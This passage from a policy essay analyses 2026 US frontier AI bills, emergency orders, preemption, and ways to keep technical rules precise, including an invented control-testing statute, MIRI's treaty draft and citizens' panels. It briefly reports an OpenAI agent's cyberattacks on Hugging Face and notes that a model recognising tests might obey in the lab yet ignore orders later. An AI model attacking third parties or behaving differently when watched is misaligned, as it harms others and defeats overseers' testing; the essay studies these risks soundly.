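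The gains were larger. Under the bill, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, a duty that both California and New York had removed from their own bills. The most important addition was the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

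Defying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be around 7% of its daily revenue. The threat of prosecution probably matters more.

The same section would also limit the government by making an emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objected that officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and given the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would give officials a power designed for stopping a model, and they could no longer use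 export controls to do so when the reason was imminent catastrophe.

Two provisions of the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are weaker than they look. First, assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If they expected $50 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. Second, a regulator could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it. The regulator is supposed to consider improvements in algorithms when setting the number, but those improvements are a reason to lower it.

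Specialists mostly welcomed the changes. In *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Sponsors' press releases collect friendly quotations, but Bullock's praise is informative because he had rejected the June draft. Anton Leicht, who had warned against building a mass movement for AI safety, thought the bill was "actually worth going for". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gave large developers a year to publish a framework, and if preemption began on the day of enactment, neither California nor the federal government could have enforced that duty during that year.

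### September, when nothing reached the floor

Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the House had voted on none of them by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

On 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to House leaders asking for urgent action. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, linked the letter to cyberattacks by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to later warnings from leaders and researchers at AI companies. The letter called these incidents "warning shots". House leaders, who decide which bills get a vote, did not schedule one that month despite the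 letter and the approaching election.

Preemption had meanwhile become a campaign subject. *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compared it to the North American trade agreement that many workers blame for lost factory jobs, and described a deep divide between how the public and the powerful think about AI. The comparison changes the question from which government should audit AI developers to whose interests Washington serves. In Schattschneider's terms, it redraws the line of conflict, and here the new line favoured people who wanted to keep the state audits.

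### Three bills after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Trahan cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress. In the post-election poll, 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote. Both results can be true, since a voter can weigh many issues and decide mainly on prices, but the second makes AI a poor explanation for the size of the Democratic victory.

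Within about a month there were three serious frontier bills. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer on 4 December, compared the three:

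| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | The government can order corrections or a pause | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
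| Binding federal safety standards | None | A model must win approval | Yes, set by the government |
| Limits on the pace of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | The regulator can cap growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The bills' treatment of state laws changed most. In June a Democrat had to accept broad preemption to get any bipartisan bill, and by December none of the three bills overrode stronger state rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", which is what Carson had wanted. Maloy, the Republican, said she supported it partly because it left Utah and other states free to set their own safeguards.

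The revised bill also made it easier for the government to stop a model. Suppose an assessor finds that a model could help someone make a pathogen and has poor safeguards, but nobody seems to be trying to make one. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have needed to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, and the developer could argue that there was none. The revised bill lets the government act when a developer has failed to mitigate the risk adequately, so the poor safeguards would be enough. Developers would also have to report near misses.

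The bills differ in how much they rely on developers to cooperate. A company that does nothing may not release its model under the MONITOR Act, but may release it under the FRONTIER Act until the government intervenes. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier than either, with evaluators testing models before a company uses them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

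The SAFE AI Act is the weakest of the three bills on start dates. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The July FRONTIER Act gave regulators 180 days to write the main rules and large developers up to a year to comply. Hashim and his colleagues call the 18-month delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem and make no similar complaint about the other two bills.

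### Whether the text had become concrete

Transformer concluded that politicians' vague statements had, in the past few months, "turned into concrete bill text that actually tackles the risks". One way to check this is to compare the bills with the five items of a precise rule.

The FRONTIER Act had already settled most of the design questions in July. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and required licensed assessors for the largest developers. It provided for a suspension if the Secretary of Commerce made a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Its weakest provision was the test, which it left to the assessors, subject to federal licensing and a comparison of benefits and risks.

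In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would have had 90 days to set up a testing programme, and violators would have paid at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate referred the bill to a committee on 29 September, and it went no further.

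Transformer is right that the text is concrete, but its claim that this was new is weaker. Congress already had a bipartisan bill with mandatory testing and a bar on release 14 months earlier, when far fewer voters were paying attention. By December 2026 there were more such bills, specialists took them more seriously, and their sponsors no longer had to trade away state law.

The newest idea is also the least concrete. The SAFE AI Act draft would let the regulator make a company set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what it puts into developing them. The regulator could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and his colleagues think would be enough to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs could be exact. For example, the regulator might allow a new model no more than twice the training computation of the last one, and an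 inspector could check the records. A limit on capability growth needs an agreed score for capability, and developers would dispute every choice of test. The draft leaves this problem to the regulator. The definition of precision allows such delegation, but much depends on whether the agency can do the work.

### Voters, Mythos and the companies

Trahan credits the voters. Bullock puts more weight on the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company announced in April 2026. The September letter also cites company leaders' own warnings. The order of events helps to separate these explanations, though it can't settle the matter:

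| Change in the federal record | When | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| The Senate removes the freeze on state laws | July 2025 | Opposition to the freeze in the states |
| A Democrat accepts preemption in return for audits | June 2026 | Mythos |
| Congress gets a bill with emergency orders | July 2026 | The Fable 5 withdrawal and the Hugging Face attack |
| Sponsors narrow the preemption clause | July 2026 | Safety groups' objections and advertisements in Massachusetts |
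| Sponsors drop preemption of stronger state laws | November and December 2026 | The midterms |
| A bill limits the pace of development | November and December 2026 | Company leaders' calls for a slowdown, and the midterms |

Mythos best explains why serious drafting began. Trahan wrote that it persuaded her to support the Great American AI Act. Bullock saw the biggest change in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing the risks. Within weeks, officials were considering mandatory approval of models before release, similar to drug regulation. Trahan and the officials were responding to a briefing on what a model could do, well before the autumn campaign.

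The public's influence is clearest on preemption. Public pressure explains the 99 to 1 vote better than any AI model does, since Mythos was still nine months away. It also helps explain why sponsors kept retreating from preemption in 2026, when polls showed little enthusiasm for leaving AI rules to the companies. But the election probably affected the bills more by changing the expected party balance in Congress than by expressing opinion about AI. In July, a Democrat who wanted a bill to pass needed Republican votes and had to accept preemption to get them. After November, she could expect a Democratic majority and had less reason to accept it. Voters who chose that majority because of the cost of living would have changed the AI bills without intending to.

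Company leaders influenced the mood more than the text of the bills. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspected that the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were spending heavily, could be the real reason for a slowdown. Better evidence comes from a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates protested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic wanted Congress to act, but its draft offered less than members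 of both parties had already proposed, so its preferences can't account for the stronger bills of December.

The clause on pace could have come from the public or from specialists. Polls found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and people inside the companies were warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The public's demand for slower development is simple enough to state in one sentence, and the part about automated research came from the specialists.

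### What stands between the drafts and a law

None of the three bills is law. All of them will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

Republican support has shrunk as the bills have grown stronger. Three Republicans sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, with Obernolte listed first. Trahan was still talking to him in early December, but he had not formally signed on to the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican, Maloy. Trahan may have lost Obernolte's support by dropping the preemption he had wanted for more than a year, though neither has said so. If that is why, the change that satisfied safety groups also made the bill harder to pass while Trump is president.

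A member of Congress can also win credit for a strict bill that has no chance of a vote, and a company has little reason to spend money fighting it until a vote becomes possible. New York's RAISE Act was also at its strictest when its sponsors introduced it, and the federal bills have not got past that early stage. Unlike the RAISE Act, which shrank with each revision, the main federal bill grew from June to July and again by December. But the RAISE Act lost the most in the last private talks before signature, and no federal frontier bill has been through such talks.

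The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait would leave it open to weakening even after it passed. If the new Congress passed the draft unchanged and the president signed it on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. Developers would have had a year and a half to ask for exemptions, and the new administration would decide how to enforce rules it had not written.

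## Ways to keep technical substance under public pressure

If one of the December bills becomes law, officials will have to write much of its technical content afterwards, while companies lobby them and most voters aren't paying attention. Advocates have several ways to protect that content. The oldest is to state a duty briefly in the statute, in words voters understand, and have an agency set the numbers.

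### "Safe and effective"

American drug law sets a general standard and leaves much of the technical detail to the Food and Drug Administration. A company must show the agency that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, amid public alarm over thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but doesn't fix the number of patients or the length of a trial. The agency defined a well-controlled trial in regulations in 1970, and it can ask for different evidence for an antibiotic than for a cancer drug.

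The Delaney Clause, which Congress had passed four years earlier, gave officials no such discretion. Advocates who want the drug-law approach would probably have to ask for it, because Lavertu found that Congress delegates less on issues that stay important to the public.

### A statute for "controllable"

Take the demand "no release until it is shown to be controllable". An invented law could turn it into six short sections:

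1. A covered model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that scores as highly as such a model on tests chosen by the Office.
2. The Office shall prescribe tests of whether a model stops when an authorised person orders it to, accepts correction, and stays within the access it has been given.
3. A model is controllable if the tests show, with 95% confidence, that it fails fewer than one time in 1,000.
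4. The Director of the Office shall decide within 90 days and publish the reasons. If the Director misses the deadline, the model stays unreleased and the developer may ask a court to order a decision.
5. A developer that releases a covered model without approval must withdraw it and pay up to 5% of its annual revenue.
6. The Office may raise or lower the numbers in sections 1 and 3 after public consultation, and must review them every year. In an emergency it may change them at once, for no more than 30 days.

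The first five sections specify the five items of a precise rule, except that section 2 leaves the choice of tests to the Office. Section 6 states who may update the threshold. This needs to be explicit because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies when a statute is unclear. The power covers both raising and lowering the threshold, unlike the equivalent power in the July FRONTIER Act.

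The statute contains starting numbers so that the law works even if the Office is slow to revise them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives an example of the delay that can otherwise result. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies had to report.

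Section 3 determines how much testing the Office must do. A model that fails exactly one time in 1,000 has a chance of 0.999^n of passing n independent tests in a row. That chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 tests, so a model would need to pass about that many in a row to win approval. If it failed once, it would need about 4,700 tests in total.

The arithmetic depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. A model that can recognise a test might obey every order in the laboratory and ignore one later. Khan points out that loss of control has no accepted measure, so section 2 assigns the Office an unsolved scientific problem. The law would at least make clear who is responsible for solving it and keep the model off the market in the meantime.

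### When the agency runs out of time

An agency's staff and tools limit how well it can enforce a release rule. Khan's study examines OpenAI's 2 June 2026 plan for federal regulation. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that "the consequence of the regulator being too busy is that the model ships".

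Suppose the agency has four teams, each working 48 weeks a year, and one evaluation takes a team six weeks. The agency can then evaluate 32 models a year. If five developers release six models each, it can evaluate all 30. If the developers double their pace to 60 models, it can't evaluate 28 of them that year. Under OpenAI's plan those 28 would go on sale untested, while under the invented statute they would wait.

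The default also affects who has a reason to fix the shortage. A developer loses nothing from an underfunded agency if unexamined models can go on sale, but if they must wait, each week of delay costs it sales and gives it a reason to lobby for a bigger agency budget. American drug law has used both defaults. Before 1962, an application took effect automatically after a set period unless the agency objected, and the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more information. A 1962 law required the agency's approval. Thirty years later, drug companies accepted a law that charged them fees to pay for more reviewers, because slow reviews were expensive for them.

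Fees can make an agency dependent on the companies it regulates, and the public also loses out when a useful model is delayed. Khan accepts that OpenAI's design avoids giving one government office the power to censor a product, and suggests a compromise where a missed deadline leads to a time-limited extension.

More money may not be enough. The Great American AI Act draft implied about $100 million a year for the center, and Khan thinks the main constraint at that level of funding is the cost of experts, because AI companies can pay them far more. An agency that hires from the companies needs rules on conflicts of interest, which OpenAI's plan doesn't include. Under the plan, the agency would also develop its measurements with the developers, but whoever designs a benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan would keep final authorship with the agency and have it publish its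 methods. Khan adds that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker to set up than a new profession of private assessors, and more independent.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Advocates can also write the detailed rule themselves and publish it behind the slogan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned about superintelligence, did this a month after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what the prohibition could look like as a treaty led by the United States and China. Its main limits are on training:

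- Above 10^24 operations, training is banned.
- Further training of an existing model is banned above 10^23 operations.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site.
- Below 10^22 operations, nobody needs permission.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's computing threshold, above which the EU only imposes extra duties. It would already have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations.

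To enforce the limits, governments would trace AI chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the earlier estimate of 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would need about 6.6 years to reach 10^24 operations. It could reach 10^22 in about 24 days, which is why the draft does not restrict runs that small.

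Better algorithms would slowly undo these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would produce as capable a model as a run of 10^24 does now, without needing approval. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general models, a step Scher and colleagues concede is controversial and normally a bad idea.

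The extra text resolves most of the hard cases that the one-sentence statement left open:

| Hard case | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| The next large training run | Banned above 10^24 operations, whatever the model might turn out to do |
| Two identical runs with different stated aims | Both count as attempts to build superintelligence if they break the limits without permission |
| A large team of copies of one model | Mostly allowed, because the limits apply to training |
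| AI that improves AI | Research towards more capable general models is restricted |

The draft also lets the head of a technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Scher and colleagues say their numbers are best guesses and that a real treaty might leave them out. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

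The conditions for lifting the ban remain loosely defined. They might include a research field with years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence.

Publishing this much detail partly answers Dean Ball's objection that the Statement on Superintelligence had no workable means of enforcement, but it makes his worry about concentrated power more concrete, since two governments would hold vetoes over the world's AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is riskier. Critics can now argue about a particular inspector or threshold, which they could not do with the original one-sentence statement.

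A full treaty text can also divide a coalition. The people who signed the statement did not endorse research restrictions or Chinese inspectors at American data centres, and pollsters who asked about a pause did not ask about either. Opponents would quote those provisions first. A poll that described the treaty's main terms would show how many of the slogan's supporters also support the treaty.

Publishing a draft is not enough to get it adopted. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a similar text two years before Scher and colleagues published theirs, and no such treaty exists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty is missing and propose building up to it in stages. Publishing a draft has worked better when legislators were already negotiating. Trahan and Obernolte, for example, strengthened their June 2026 draft after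 criticism.

### Endorsements and the 1988 insurance measures

Few voters will read a treaty or a 269-page bill, but they may know who supports it. The political scientist Arthur Lupia tested how far that knowledge can replace reading by studying California voters, who faced five competing insurance measures in November 1988. The measures' sponsors, listed in the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, included the insurance industry, trial lawyers and Ralph Nader.

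Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters in Los Angeles. He asked which measures would do certain things, such as give discounts to good drivers or limit lawyers' fees, and where the insurance industry stood on each measure. He could then compare well-informed voters who knew the industry's position with two groups of poorly informed voters, those who knew its position and those who didn't. The table shows how far each poorly informed group's vote was from that of the well-informed voters, in percentage points:

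| Measure | Sponsor | Knew the industry's position | Did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| Proposition 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Proposition 103 | Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| Proposition 104 | Insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 |

Voters who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurers wanted voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. The match was partly due to the scoring, which gave people credit for some questions they left blank. If blanks earn nothing and wrong answers are penalized, the gaps between these voters and the well-informed grow to between 3 and 8 points. The gaps for voters who didn't know what the insurers wanted are still between 11 and 36 points, so the main result holds.

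The shortcut worked because the insurers had an obvious interest in the outcome, understood the measures and took a position on every one. A driver who believed that insurers wanted higher prices could vote against whatever they supported. The insurers therefore had reason to hide their involvement, and gave money to groups that appeared to represent consumers. Nader's measure passed narrowly, although the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103* reported that the insurers' $60 million campaign had persuaded many voters that the measure might raise their premiums.

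A later test was less encouraging. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling stations in San Diego in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. As in Lupia's study, voters who knew that the utilities opposed it voted much like those who knew the basic facts. But neither group was more likely than uninformed voters to vote in line with its own stated views on energy.

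Most people's votes matched their views. The mismatches were mainly among people who favoured renewable energy but voted no, which Burnett and colleagues interpret as a defence against a complicated proposal. They acknowledge that some of these voters may instead have liked the aim and correctly judged the measure to be a bad one. On either reading, a technical ballot measure on frontier models would start at a disadvantage, because people who supported its aim might vote no if they found it confusing.

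The legal scholar Michael Kang (2003) argues that ballot measures confuse voters because voters have too few cues, such as endorsements, rather than because they are ignorant or campaigns spend heavily. He would therefore strengthen the cues, while Burnett and colleagues would print key information on the ballot itself. In later work, Lupia and McCubbins add that endorsements become more reliable when the law punishes lying or forces groups to disclose their spending.

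AI companies send a much less clear signal than insurers did in 1988. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois audit law, which a voter could take as a sign that the law was sensible or that it was weak. Voters need endorsers whose interests they understand and who read the amendments. Common Sense Media read the amendments to SB 243 and withdrew its support, but the bill still passed easily.

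### Narrow groups or a broad movement

A group can follow amendments more easily if it cares about one subject. This is one advantage of Leicht's alternative to a mass movement, separate organisations that each represent one constituency on the AI issues closest to it. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Leicht suggests that unions could do the same on work and artists on copyright. He expects such groups to be harder for other causes to take over and less likely to damage safety organisations by association. They would also send legislators a clearer message, and young people who ask for protection from sexual images will notice if they get something else.

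Encode's record partly supports his case. It co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, so a group with a narrow base did bring its existing standing to technical bills on frontier models. But SB 1047 was vetoed, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed.

The harder problem is finding people who will campaign for frontier evaluations. Parents organise around chatbots, residents around data centres and the Teamsters around truck drivers' jobs, and each group asks for the rule that would help it. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would protect everyone a little, so no group has a strong reason to organise for it.

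John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, supports a broad movement. He told Transformer that his main concern is human extinction but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He would approach people who are worried about their children, their jobs or a nearby data centre, and connect those worries to the larger risk. The Transformer article cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The poll suggests that a campaign about extinction alone would have too few supporters to worry legislators.

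Indirect approaches have so far led mostly to rules about buildings and chatbots. The best example in Sherman's favor is Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career opposing the power of billionaires. He met the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley in February 2026, and later backed a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The order of events doesn't prove that the meeting persuaded him, but the bill brought the specialists' main fear to his much larger audience.

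Sherman's career also illustrates Leicht's worry about reputation. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips spread of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Leicht conceded to Transformer that he had no solution to the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

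A coalition could form around a measure that its members want for different reasons. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) looked for policies that could satisfy both people worried about catastrophe and those worried about present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. They suggested better ways of measuring AI systems, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, clear liability and more expertise in government.

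Laws in California and Illinois have since given this idea some support, although different campaigns won them. California's SB 1119 requires audits of children's chatbots, Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, and a larger auditing profession would help enforce both. Arnold and Toner don't claim that their list is a complete agenda or easy to achieve. A coalition that agrees only on the word "audit" may also accept an audit that checks very little.

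### Citizens' panels in Switzerland and Ireland

In a citizens' panel, organisers choose a small group of ordinary people, usually partly by lot, give them time with experts and ask them to agree on recommendations. This tests whether people want more technical rules after learning about the subject.

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes a Swiss panel that met over two weekends in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers drew 40 of them, weighting the draw so that the panel would resemble the population. The panel heard from AI specialists and two members of parliament, chose five priorities, and drafted 20 proposals on the final day.

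Its proposals for policymakers included:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies
- an independent body to check that AI providers and users follow ethical standards and good practice
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- federal recognition of a label for work made by humans, backed by a tamper-proof digital signature
- a task force on cybercrime

None of the 20 proposals mentions compute thresholds, tests of models before release or incident reports. The label proposal is the most technical. The audit proposal names a body but leaves the criteria to others, and the levy proposal sets no rate and no method for establishing that AI caused a job loss.

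The panel's members wanted offices, funding, training and legislation rather than simple bans, which fits the preference for standards over a ban in the American polls. On average, their view of AI also became more favourable.

The panel's proposals didn't reflect every concern in the earlier survey. Of the 734 people who replied, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% who were worried about job losses. Job losses became one of the panel's five priorities, while uncontrollable AI appears only in a general appeal to limit how much AI systems decide for themselves. The programme may partly explain this, since the EPFL AI Center lists sessions on the history of AI, how it works, the resources it uses, digital sovereignty and regulation, but none on testing frontier models. The panel also had only four days to learn the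 subject, choose priorities and write 20 proposals.

An Irish panel had a narrower subject and more time than the Swiss panel. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in health care. Their 25 recommendations were built around the principle that AI should always work alongside humans, and they asked for strong legislation. Both panels concentrated on institutions and principles.

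Ireland also shows that a government can weaken a panel's wording afterwards. A citizens' assembly there recommended in 2021 that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government instead put a weaker text to a referendum, under which the state would only "strive" to support care within families. About 74% of voters rejected it in March 2024, for various reasons.

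In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The assembly's organisers could get more precise answers by giving members a draft law to decide on. Members without technical training could decide who approves a model, what happens when the regulator misses a deadline, and how small the chance of failure must be, while specialists design the tests.
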